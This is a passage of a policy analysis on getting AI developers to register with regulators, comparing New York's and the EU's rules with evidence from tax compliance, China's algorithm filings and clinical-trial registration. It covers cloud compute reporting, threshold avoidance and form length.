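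| What the IRS receives from others | Typical income | Share misreported | Projected underreported tax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Full reports only | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors, farms, rent | 55% | $179 billion |

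The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the dollar projections assume that behaviour hasn't changed since. Newer estimates were due in fall 2025. None had appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Barry Johnson, who ran the IRS's research arm when it published the 2022 projections, explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's leadership is reviewing the method.

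The IRS's 55 percent figure for sole proprietors is the share of income dollars misreported, mostly by people who did file, so it doesn't predict how many AI providers would fail to register. The comparison between rows is more useful. Every fact on New York's disclosure statement or in the EU database comes from the developer alone, so registration currently belongs in the bottom row, with income subject to little or no third-party reporting.

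Unlike the second row, the top row also involves withholding, in which the employer pays the tax and the worker needn't do anything. The AI equivalent would be an app store that files a basic record itself when a developer uploads a product. No AI registry appears to have tried this.

Third-party reports work because the third party has little reason to lie. Wages lower an employer's taxable profit, so it gains nothing by understating them. In a large firm, many people see the accounts, and one resentful employee can expose false ones. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez built a formal model of this risk, which explains why collusion is easier in a family business than in a bank. A cloud company's billing records are similarly reliable because the company loses money if it records fewer hours than the customer used. A small reseller that rents machines to two or three friends is more like the family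 business, where collusion is easier.

### Matching the report and moving the lie

Ecuador's experience suggests that good reports are not enough on their own. The tax authority compared companies' income tax returns with information from other sources and notified firms whose reported revenue looked too low. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that most of these firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and when the notice included the authority's estimate, they raised it to match.

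The firms also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue according to the 2014 working paper by Carrillo and colleagues. Suppose a firm reported $100,000 in revenue and $90,000 in costs, and the authority had evidence of $150,000 in revenue. If the firm amends its return to show $150,000 in revenue and $138,000 in costs, its reported profit rises from $10,000 to $12,000. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it pays $500 more in tax. If it had raised only its reported revenue, it would have paid $12,500 more.

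Most of those costs look invented, because they jumped only after a notice and nearly cancelled the correction. Some may have been real, since a firm that hides sales has a reason to hide the matching purchases too. Joel Slemrod and colleagues found a milder version of this response in the United States, where payment-card companies have had to report merchants' receipts to the IRS since 2011. Affected small businesses reported more sales, but higher claimed expenses offset much of the increase.

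Carrillo and colleagues concluded that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to increase tax revenue much in low-income economies, though it could become useful as it covers more transactions and the tax authority gets better at checking the rest of the tax return.

An AI registry should expect a response like that of the firms that claimed 96 cents in extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue they reported. A provider that learns an app store has reported its product can't deny that the product exists, but it can still describe a tool that ranks job applicants as one that "organises" them, or claim a research exemption. Third-party reports would therefore turn some non-filers into misreporters, so inspectors should concentrate on the fields no outsider can confirm, chiefly the intended purpose and the claimed exemption.

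The firms that ignored Ecuador's notices show another weak point. The chance of being caught through a report is roughly the product of three chances: that some business's report covers the developer, that the office connects the report to the right legal entity, and that it follows up. If these are 80, 50 and 25 percent (invented figures), then

p = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10

Widening the reports to cover everyone would raise p only to 12.5 percent, while following up every match would raise it to 40 percent. An office with one or two enforcement staff could easily spend its effort collecting data that it has no time to use.

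### Who sees what

Several kinds of business hold records that could help a registry, and none of them sees a developer whole.

| Business | What its records show | What it usually can't see | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Chip-hours, chip types, network links, who pays | The code, the data, the finished product's purpose | Labs that train large models on rented machines |
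| Model-hosting sites | Model files, their size, the uploader's description | The person behind an account, what downloaders do | Developers of open models, some ordinary providers |
| App stores | Product description, seller's identity and country | Which model runs the product, unless they ask | Ordinary providers that sell to consumers |
| Payment firms | Merchant's legal name, bank account, sales | What the software does | Ordinary providers with paying customers, some agent operators |
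| Public buyers | Intended purpose, contract, supplier's name | Anything the supplier does for other clients | Ordinary providers that sell to government |

Cloud reports would add least for large frontier developers, the firms a registry might most want to cover. Several of them own their data centres, and a cloud provider's records don't cover a customer's private machines. The press also already follows these firms. Cloud reports would be more useful for a lab approaching a threshold, because the registry may not be watching it and the lab may not be counting its own compute carefully.

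Customers are the best-informed reporters on ordinary providers. An employer that buys software to reject job applicants knows what it's for, however the seller describes it. Payment firms could supply names in bulk, but the regulator would have to pick out the AI companies from a list of software sellers.

Agent operators are the hardest to reach through third-party reports and checks, because someone who runs an open model on a home computer may leave no account or payment record. Operators who use a commercial service do leave these records, and the service may be able to check who they are.

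### What a cloud provider can count

A cloud provider can estimate a customer's training operations from the customer's bills. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates the use of such records as deployable now. Providers already log the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn to bill customers and detect fraud.

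A cloud provider would notice a customer whose training run reached New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, because the run would take about 69 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Real training runs get less than the maximum, and this estimate assumes 40 percent. On 20,000 chips, the run would take nearly five months and cost $139 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

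A customer could split the work between providers so that none of them saw the total. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would partly address this. Each provider would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If reports began at 5 percent of New York's threshold, or about 3.5 million chip-hours, a lab would need more than twenty providers to reach the threshold without being reported. It would also have to make their machines work together, which is difficult because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. The registry would still have to add up the reports from different providers and connect subsidiaries with different names.

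Chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people may use as many chip-hours as one that trains a new model, but only training counts towards the thresholds. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

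Even software that is 95 percent accurate can flag mostly the wrong customers when few customers are training big models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 20 of whom are training big models, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both groups. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so fewer than three in ten flagged customers would be training big models. A flag is therefore a reason to question the customer, but a poor basis for a fine.

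In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers and set reporting duties for developers above a compute threshold and for large computing clusters, meaning those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast networking. At full speed, such a cluster would pass New York's threshold in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the episode as a sign that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but it is weak evidence because the order lasted only fifteen months and produced no public evidence of how complete or accurate the reports were.

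### Making it illegal to use an unregistered model

Reports by third parties leave enforcement to the state, but *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed giving customers part of the job. Developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the strongest public model, would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods and known capabilities to a government office. Governments would then make it unlawful for companies, individuals and governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers could ask a developer for proof that it had registered.

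*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, recommends a public, searchable list with a unique number for each model, digital certificates, and a stamp that developers can display. Customers who used an unregistered model would face fines in proportion to their size. Customers' duties could start six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give them time to learn the rules. Fines on developers would be a secondary tool.

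McKernon and colleagues cite precedents in which private firms already check on other people. Banks must verify who their customers are. American pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. Many employers use a government system, E-Verify, to confirm that a new worker may legally work. McKernon and colleagues expect similar checks for AI to work best between businesses, where a phone maker or search engine would demand a contractual guarantee from its supplier. They don't think prosecuting individual users would be a good use of public money.

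A ban could give a large developer a far stronger incentive to register than a fine would. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $27 million a day. If a ban stopped a tenth of its sales, each day off the register would cost it $2.7 million, compared with $1,000 a day under New York's law. The regulator's chance of catching such a firm would hardly matter, because the firm's own customers would detect that it was unregistered.

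However, customers can't easily tell whether the ban applies, because they are no better able than the registry to know whether an unlisted model is below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues argue that developers should guarantee either that a model is registered or that it demonstrably doesn't need to be. This seems workable for a phone maker with a legal department. But a dental clinic that buys scheduling software from a company that rents its model through another company won't know which model it is using or who trained it.

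The ban on use also gives the office that controls the register something close to the power to license. Hadfield and colleagues want substantial penalties for deceptive disclosure, including, at a minimum, removal from the register. Removal would have little effect on a developer without the ban, but with it, removal takes the product off the market. That may be acceptable, but McKernon and colleagues say that their registry should include no licensing requirements, and a legislature would need to limit removal strictly to keep the registry from becoming a licensing system.

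São Paulo's state government gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets if they asked for receipts with their taxpayer number on them, and let them check online whether the shop had filed the sale. Joana Naritomi found that retailers' reported revenue rose by about a fifth over four years. Without a reward like this or a real risk of a fine, customers will probably not look up a model's registration number.

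The EU already has a narrow use ban. Article 26(8) of the AI Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database and requires them to inform the supplier. Like the Act's other duties on users of high-risk systems, it appears to start only in December 2027. The ban affects only firms that sell to government, but those buyers know the system's purpose, so they can check registration better than almost anyone else.

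### China's filings

China has come closest to a working test of gatekeepers in AI. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Since 15 August 2023, generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. The generative AI rules don't cover products for internal use.

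By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Another 105 products built on models that had already been through the process had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The national total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These counts show steady growth, but the regulator doesn't publish how many services should have filed. The process is also more demanding than registration in New York or the EU, because officials examine the service and can hold back its release. A developer that doesn't file may therefore be avoiding the examination rather than the paperwork.

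China requires app stores to enforce some of its AI rules. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023. Article 13 requires app stores to verify the security assessment and filing of such apps, and to refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules. Two weeks before China's generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a permit.

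That was quick, but unlawful products remained available. In April 2025 the regulator began a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, including products that offered generative AI to the public without filing or registering. It reported dealing with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents in the first phase. This figure can't be compared directly with the 346, because the campaign also covered face-swapping, fraud and other misuse, and one filed model can support hundreds of products. Still, thousands of unlawful products were available more than two years after app stores became responsible for checking. The gatekeepers seem to have handled well-known apps in the main stores much better than small products inside other platforms.

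The effect of the stores is also hard to separate from other conditions in China. Companies there have many reasons to stay on good terms with the internet regulator, and foreign chatbots are mostly unavailable without tools to get around the national firewall. The same rule would probably achieve less in a country without those conditions.

### Medical journals and the trial register

Clinical trial registration is a test of the same idea outside China's political system. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, after a 1997 law required sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. Researchers often didn't register. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials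 starting from July 2005 had to be registered before they enrolled their first patient, and trials already under way had until 13 September that year.

Between May and October 2005 the number of registered trials rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. The first 13,000 had taken five years to register. Deborah Zarin, who ran the register, and two colleagues reported the figures that December. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because part of the jump was a one-time backlog of older trials and the journals' rule also covered trials that the 1997 law didn't. Even so, the timing is hard to explain by anything other than the journals' rule.

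The law worked less well for a later duty. Since 2007 American sponsors of many trials have had to post their results on the same website, normally within a year of finishing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them $10,000 a day, ten times New York's rate for an unregistered AI developer. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41 percent had met the deadline and about 64 percent had posted results at any point. The FDA had not yet fined anybody.

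Posting results takes far more work than registering, and the results may be embarrassing. K and X are therefore both higher for posting, so the comparison overstates the advantage of gatekeepers. But the fine did little to deter because p was close to zero, whereas researchers faced the editors' rule every time they wanted to publish in a leading journal.

An AI registry could copy some features of the editors' rule. The leading journals adopted it together, so none lost papers to a competitor by being strict. A trial that had already enrolled patients couldn't go back and comply, so sponsors couldn't wait to see whether anyone would ask. Each trial had a number, so checking took a minute. App stores could meet similar conditions fairly easily, since Apple and Google run the two that matter most outside China. Cloud computing has many more suppliers, so a strict one could lose customers.

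Gatekeepers can also be careless about enforcing their conditions. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues looked at 323 trials published in 2008 in leading journals in three medical fields. Only 46 percent were registered before they ended, with a clearly stated main outcome. The journals published more than a quarter of the trials without any registration. In about a third of the properly registered trials, the registered outcomes differed in some way from those in the article. Making registration a condition of publication produced plenty of entries, but nobody was paid to compare them with the papers, much as Ecuador's tax office left costs unchecked.

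### What reports and checks cost

A cloud report can reveal more than registration does, whereas a wage report gives the tax office a number the worker would have had to provide anyway. The cloud report may show that a company is training a large model months before the company announces it, and a leak would help rivals and attackers. Registries can limit the damage by collecting only totals above a threshold and nothing about code or data. Identity checks are more intrusive. Ansari describes proposals that would have cloud providers record a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also build their own models, so a lab might reasonably object to explaining its plans to a competitor.

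Businesses that must make these checks will pass on the cost or refuse customers who are hard to check. If verifying a seller costs an app store $20 (an assumed figure) and the store has 100,000 AI products, the first round costs $2 million. Apple could easily absorb that, but it might put a small independent store out of business. The larger worry is that stores will be too cautious. A store that faces a heavy fine for listing one unregistered product, and loses only a few dollars of commission by rejecting a lawful one, will reject anything doubtful. This would most hurt small providers with unusual products, including many that had no duty to register. A rule could reduce this problem by protecting any store that checked the register in good faith, and by letting providers quickly get a certificate that they do not have to register.

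Some developers will also move to where nobody reports on them. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that when rich countries pressed tax havens to sign information-sharing agreements from 2009 onwards, evaders mostly moved their bank deposits to havens that hadn't signed and brought little of the money home. A developer can similarly rent machines abroad, buy its own, or offer a product through a website instead of an app store.

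Developers differ in how easily they can avoid these checks. A frontier lab can train a model in another country, but it wants American and European customers, so a check at the point of sale would still catch it. Ordinary providers mostly depend on the big stores, payment firms and corporate buyers, and few would give up those channels to avoid a short form, though they might if registering exposed them to expensive further duties. Agent operators can avoid the checks easily, and this is getting easier, because open models that can run an agent are free to download. Strict checks on commercial agent services could push the more secretive users, who are the users it is most important to register, towards running agents on their own computers.

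## How long forms and thresholds affect registration

A developer that is willing to register still has to learn that the duty applies to it, work out what the form requires, and fill the form in. The filing cost, K, in the registration condition includes all three burdens. Legislators who want to cut red tape usually shorten the form, which makes it quicker to fill in and perhaps somewhat easier to understand, but doesn't help developers learn that the duty applies to them.

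A large frontier developer in New York can fill in the disclosure statement quickly, because it consists mostly of names and addresses. Gathering the information takes longer, since someone has to work out who held five percent of a private company at any point in the past five years. OpenAI can easily tell that the duty applies to it, but this is harder for a group of companies whose combined revenue is close to $500 million.

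For an ordinary provider in the EU, most of the burden of registration is probably finding out whether it has to register. The firm has to know that the AI Act exists, read Annex III, decide whether its product is on the list, and decide whether an exemption applies. Suppose this takes six hours, working out the form takes one hour, filling it in takes 90 minutes, and staff time costs €40 an hour. Halving the time spent filling in the form would save the firm €30. A reliable online questionnaire that let it find out in ten minutes whether it had to register would save about €233.

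Firms that don't have to register still have to check whether the rule covers them. The European Commission's rough figures imply that about 74,250 EU companies with ten or more employees develop AI, and that about 7,425 of them might have a high-risk system to register. If each of the 74,250 spends three hours checking (an assumed figure), the checking costs €8.9 million. The registrations, at the Commission's estimate of two and a half hours each, cost about €740,000. A vague threshold can therefore cost businesses far more than a long form. Many firms will not check at all, and nobody records the cost to those that check and find they don't have to register, because they file nothing.

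### Belgium's shorter letters

The best evidence on simplification comes from Belgium, where the tax authority let De Neve and colleagues vary its communications with income taxpayers in four experiments covering the tax years 2014 to 2016. Three experiments tested simpler letters. The fourth showed online filers a pie chart of government spending, which had no effect on the income they reported. None of the experiments changed the tax return itself.

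The new reminder to people who hadn't filed a return was one page instead of two and emphasised the new deadline. The old reminder to people who hadn't paid was a long technical letter that scattered the important facts among details useful only to the tax office. The researchers cut it to what the taxpayer had to do and highlighted the amount and the deadline. They also addressed people by name, though simplified tax bills without the name worked just as well.

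| Letter | People in the experiment | Acted in time, old letter | Acted in time, simplified letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | 1,216,317 | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| Reminder to file | 148,925 | 31.7% | 34.3% |
| Reminder to pay | 229,751 | 44.7% | 54.9% |

"In time" means within 60 days for the bill, 21 days for the filing reminder and 14 days for the payment reminder.

The filing reminder is the tax letter most like a registration notice. Simplifying it raised filing by 2.6 percentage points, or 8 percent, and adding a sentence about penalties raised it by another 2.8 points. Simplifying the payment reminder raised payment by 23 percent. Simplifying the tax bill had little effect, probably because the old version already grouped the required steps together. Simplification seems to work by fixing unclear letters, so a registry that starts with a clear notice shouldn't expect a further gain from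 simplifying it.

The simpler letter's effect on payment of overdue tax also shrank, from 10.3 percentage points after 14 days to 6.9 after 30 and 1.0 after 180. By then the tax authority had sent registered letters, seized part of some people's income and sent bailiffs, and 84.5 percent of those who received the old letter had paid something. The simpler letter mostly made people pay sooner, which saved the authority the trouble of chasing them.

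To estimate what the letter would have done alone, the researchers used a rule taxpayers didn't know about. The authority pursued debts above a certain size more often, so the chance of enforcement jumped from 21 to 36 percent at that size. The researchers compared people just above and below this cutoff to measure the effect of the extra enforcement. They calculate that without any enforcement, the simpler letter would have raised payment near the cutoff by 7.7 points after six months, about half of the gain there at two weeks.

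An AI registry with few inspectors is closer to this hypothetical case than to the Belgian tax authority. Its gain from a clear letter might last longer, because it could chase few of the developers who ignored an unclear one. But Belgian taxpayers knew they might face bailiffs, so a registry that has never fined anyone might get a smaller initial response.

The simplified reminder cost about €0.05 for each extra euro it raised, compared with €0.31 for enforcement. This advantage depends on the size of the mailing. The authority spent €79,550 on the change, including €69,300 on designing the letter, and spread that cost over about 205,000 recipients. If a registry spent €69,300 on designing a reminder, sent it to 1,000 unregistered providers and got the same response as in Belgium, it would gain 26 registrations at nearly €2,700 each. But a registry has to write some letter anyway, and making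 it clear needn't cost much more.

People who were late two years in a row responded to a second simplified reminder as strongly as to the first. Recipients of a simplified reminder were 1.3 percentage points more likely to pay on time the next year, but the effect in the year after that was too small to distinguish from zero.

The letters worked best on people with a middling payment record and had little effect on those who pay readily or were very likely to default. A clear reminder would probably help ordinary providers that meant to register but had not yet done so. It would have little effect on a firm that is hiding or a frontier developer whose lawyers read the statute themselves, and it can't reach a provider whose address the registry doesn't have.

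Evidence on forms, as opposed to letters, is easier to find outside tax enforcement. Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues ran an experiment with the American tax preparer H&R Block. Its staff used families' tax returns to fill in much of the federal application for student aid and helped with the rest. Among high-school seniors whose families got this help, 36 percent completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28 percent in the control group. Families that received only information about the aid did no better than the control group. Students stood to gain thousands of dollars, so an AI registry shouldn't expect an effect that large. But filling in part of a form for people can evidently work where information alone doesn't. A registry could take a company's name, address and directors from the national company register and ask the developer only to confirm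 them. Belgium already sends about a third of its taxpayers a completed return that needs no further action.

### How many questions to ask

Every question on a form gives the registry information about the developers who answer it and puts some others off registering. Suppose that everyone would register if there were no questions, and that each question lowers registration by two percentage points. With n questions, the share that registers is 1 − 0.02n, and the number of answers for each developer who should have registered is

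n(1 − 0.02n)

| Questions | Developers registered, out of 100 | Answers per developer who should register | Developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 80 |

Registering more developers matters more than collecting more answers, because an office can write to a registered developer for a fact the form left out, or inspect its records, but it can't ask anything of a developer it has never heard of. A 25-question form would collect the most answers in total but miss half of the developers. Forms with 10 and 40 questions would collect the same number of answers, but the shorter one would register four times as many developers.

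The developers who drop out may also be the ones the office most needs to find. Suppose that 20 of the 100 have risky systems and would find the questions awkward to answer. Each question lowers registration by four points among these 20 and by one and a half points among the other 80, so the average is still two points. With 10 questions, 68 ordinary developers and 12 risky ones register. With 25 questions, the form collects the most answers overall, but only 50 ordinary developers and no risky ones register, so it collects no answers about the systems that the register exists to track.

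If the risky systems belong mainly to large companies with legal departments, a long form might drive away only harmless small firms, and their absence would matter less. Regulators can't tell from the register whether the missing firms are harmless, because it lists only the developers who registered.

Each added question is unlikely to deter the same number of developers. One about the company's address probably deters almost nobody, whereas one about the source of its training data might deter many. A registry should therefore focus less on the number of questions than on the few that require legal advice or reveal sensitive information.

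### A short first form

A registry can avoid much of the trade-off by asking everyone a few questions and asking more only of those whose answers suggest a risk. In the example above, a first form with five questions would bring in 74 ordinary developers and 16 risky ones. The registry could then send 20 further questions to those 16. If three quarters of them replied, it would have detailed records on 12 risky developers instead of none, and names for 90 developers instead of 50. It would collect 690 answers, compared with 1,250 from the 25-question form, but they would be more useful.

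New York's rule already works roughly like this, since the disclosure statement is short and the office may ask for further information.

Two-stage forms work less well over time, because developers learn which answer leads to the longer form and some will avoid giving it, much as the Ecuadorian firms adjusted whichever line the tax office couldn't check. An office can limit this by sending the second form to a random few of the developers who reported a low risk. A developer that expects the extra questions may also decide not to register, just as it might if the first form were long. Splitting the form reduces the immediate work but not the scrutiny that follows, which is part of the exposure cost, X.

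### One form for several authorities

Developers that sell in several places may have to give the same facts to several authorities. The EU's One Stop Shop for VAT is a useful model for avoiding this. Since July 2021, it has let an online seller register in one EU country and file a single VAT return there for its consumer sales across the Union. The EU introduced the scheme along with other VAT changes, so its separate effect on compliance is hard to measure, but it clearly removes a lot of duplicate work.

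The AI Act already lets organisations reuse documents in this way. The EU's 2026 amendments let smaller companies use one simplified technical form that assessment bodies must accept, and let organisations refer to a data protection assessment they have already done. Under Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a provider whose product falls under several EU laws draws up a single declaration of conformity for all of them. Most high-risk registrations also go into one database, so a provider needn't file separately in each of the 27 member states.

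Sharing a form between the EU and New York would save little work, because the two authorities collect mostly different information. New York's statement covers a company and its owners, while the EU's database covers systems and its notification covers models. The overlap is mostly the company's legal name, address and contacts. Registries could at least identify companies in the same way. Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies that trade in financial markets, and the public record behind each code can show the parent company. The code would also help registries match reports from cloud providers to the right firm.

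A common form can easily grow too long as each authority adds its own questions. Suppose three authorities each want ten questions, six of them identical. A merged form would have 18 questions. A developer that registers with all three would save 12 questions, but one that registers with a single authority would face 18 instead of 10. Under the two-point rule, registration in that second group would fall from 80 to 64 percent. It would be better to share the six common questions and put each authority's other four on a separate page, so that small local providers would still face only 10.

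### Staying just below the line

Some firms avoid a form by making sure the rule doesn't cover them. Economists detect this by counting the firms of each size. If firms don't respond to a threshold, the count should change smoothly across it. Unusually many firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it mean that some have changed either what they do or what they report.

Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez studied such a threshold in Spain, where a special unit of the tax agency monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million more closely. They found a cluster of firms reporting revenue just below €6 million. The clustering was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, which makes sense if firms fear inspectors more when there are records to check.

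Finland's VAT threshold was €8,500 of annual sales for much of the period that Jarkko Harju, Tuomas Matikka and Timo Rauhanen studied, and small businesses clustered just below it. Two reforms helped the researchers separate the effect of the tax from that of the paperwork. Clustering changed little when one reform reduced the tax for firms just above the threshold, but it fell when the other let small firms file less often. The researchers concluded that owners were staying below the threshold mainly to avoid the paperwork.

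Simpler forms should therefore reduce avoidance where the problem is K, as in Finland, but have little effect where it is X, as in Spain. Ordinary AI providers are probably like the small Finnish businesses, at least while registration is their only new duty. Companies near New York's thresholds are more like the Spanish ones, because crossing a threshold also requires them to have a safety framework, report incidents and pay a share of the office's costs.

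### Compute and revenue thresholds

A lab that has planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 0.99 × 10^26 and stay outside New York's definition of a frontier model. It would lose little. As a rough rule, a model improves by a similar step each time training compute grows tenfold, and cutting the run by 10 percent gives up less than 5 percent of one such step:

log₁₀(1.1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.046

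To stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations, a lab that had planned to use 5 × 10^26 would have to cut its compute by 80 percent, which is far too much for a company competing at the frontier. Deliberate avoidance is therefore a problem mainly among labs already near the threshold.

Some labs may fall below the threshold without trying to. As training methods improve, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations in two years may produce a better model than a run above the threshold does today, but New York's threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it. It is also unclear how labs should count some computing, such as what they use to produce synthetic training data with another model.

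Revenue is harder to shrink but easier to delay. Suppose a company expects revenue of $505 million and would owe the $1.2 million cost share from the earlier invented example. Turning away $6 million of sales at a 20 percent profit margin would also cost it $1.2 million, so it would gain nothing. Moving a $6 million contract from December to January would cost almost nothing and keep the company off the register for another year, though a growing company would pass the threshold the next year anyway. New York's rule counts the revenue of affiliates, so the company can't easily avoid registering by splitting in two.

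The EU has a better defence against compute avoidance, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is only a presumption. Under the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A designated provider must wait six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment. A lab that stops at 0.99 × 10^25 operations therefore can't be sure it has escaped the rule, which makes stopping there less attractive. But the Commission's discretion also means that providers can't know for certain from their own records whether the rule will cover them, which makes it harder for them to learn about the duty.

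Legislators could also set the registration threshold well below the threshold for heavier duties. If New York required labs to register at 10^25 operations and kept its safety duties at 10^26, a lab that trimmed its run to just under 10^26 would still have to register, and the office could see how close the run came to the higher threshold. To avoid registering as well, the lab would have to use less than a tenth of the compute that triggers the safety duties. The lower threshold would also bring in more companies, including some that present little risk, so it makes sense only if the first form is very short.

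Another remedy is to replace one large jump with several smaller ones. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the legislators' reasons for the EU's amendments, companies that outgrow the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise now keep some of its privileges because lawmakers wanted to smooth the move into rules designed for large companies. The extra tier gives firms less reason to stop growing at the first limit, but it also creates a second limit that they may want to avoid.

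### Declaring one's own system low-risk

Some thresholds depend on the provider's own judgement. A system used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III normally counts as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude otherwise if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion, and the provider can save a lot of money by reaching it. The Commission has estimated that documentation and the provision of information alone cost about €8,000 combined for a high-risk system.

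Under Article 49(2) of the EU AI Act, providers that exempted themselves from the high-risk rules still had to enter the system in the EU database, so they couldn't use the exemption to avoid being recorded. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union proposed in November 2025, would have deleted this duty and required providers only to write down their assessment and keep it. The law firm Morrison Foerster welcomed the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* as relief for "a vast number of businesses".

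The Commission's own calculation, published with the proposal, supports a much more modest claim. It started from 222,750 EU companies that use AI, assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10 percent of those have a high-risk application and that at most 20 percent of those could claim the exemption:

222,750 × 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,485 companies

Each registration would take two and a half hours and, at €40 an hour, cost €100. The total saving would therefore be €148,500 a year, about one two-thousandth of the lowest estimate for the whole package. Even if 15 percent of developers had a high-risk application and half of them claimed the exemption, only about 5,600 companies would be involved.

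The estimate leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of EU firms, and providers based outside the EU. It also values paperwork at an hourly wage, although people often behave as if it cost them more. Youssef Benzarti found that many Americans give up tax deductions worth hundreds of dollars to avoid the record-keeping. The true burden could be several times €100 for a small firm, but it would still be small next to the cost of being classified as high-risk.

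EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) cited the €100 figure as an argument against the proposal. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, joined a letter to EU lawmakers from 60 organisations, independent public authorities and individuals. The signatories argued that deletion would turn the Act into a form of self-regulation, since developers would decide for themselves whether their systems were risky and regulators would struggle to find the developers who had decided wrongly.

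They were probably right about the trade-off, although the duty to register exemptions protects against less than they suggest. A firm that has never heard of Annex III won't register its exemption, and neither will a firm determined to hide. Article 49(2) mainly catches firms that did the analysis and reached a convenient answer. It forces a provider that misuses the exemption to either put its claim on record or break a second rule. Otherwise, that provider would look the same from outside as one whose product has nothing to do with Annex III.

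The claims are also quick to review. At 15 minutes each, one official could read all 1,485 in a little over nine working weeks. Checking all 74,250 AI developers to find the same firms would take 50 times as long, even if a list of those developers existed.

The final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI keeps the duty to register and shortens the form. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* calls these registrations "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability but says the requirements should be more proportionate. National authorities can ask for the provider's written assessment.

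The European Union's amendment cuts the number of items that self-exempted providers must submit from nine to seven. It removes the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. Providers still have to give contact details for themselves, for anyone who files on their behalf and for any authorised representative. They must also give the system's name, its intended purpose, the exemption condition they rely on, and whether the system is still on the market.

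Dropping the summary fits with using a short first form and asking questions later. The summary was probably the hardest item to write, and it was the most likely to need a lawyer's review. An inspector can still compare the stated purpose with the claimed condition and ask for the full assessment if they don't match. For example, an inspector should notice if a tool that "ranks job applicants" claims to perform a narrow procedural task.

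Cutting the list of countries is stranger. The list takes a minute to fill in, and it showed each of the 27 national supervisors which entries concerned it. Without it, each supervisor may assume that another country will ask the questions. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 49(4) also still requires the deleted list for systems in the closed section on law enforcement, migration and border control.

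Nobody has tested whether a form with seven items would get more providers to register than one with nine, and the shorter form saves so little time that any effect may be small. The Commission could test this by showing a random half of providers an optional box for their reasons and comparing how many in each group abandon the form before submitting it. The test would not cover providers who never open the form.

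## What developers gain or lose by registering

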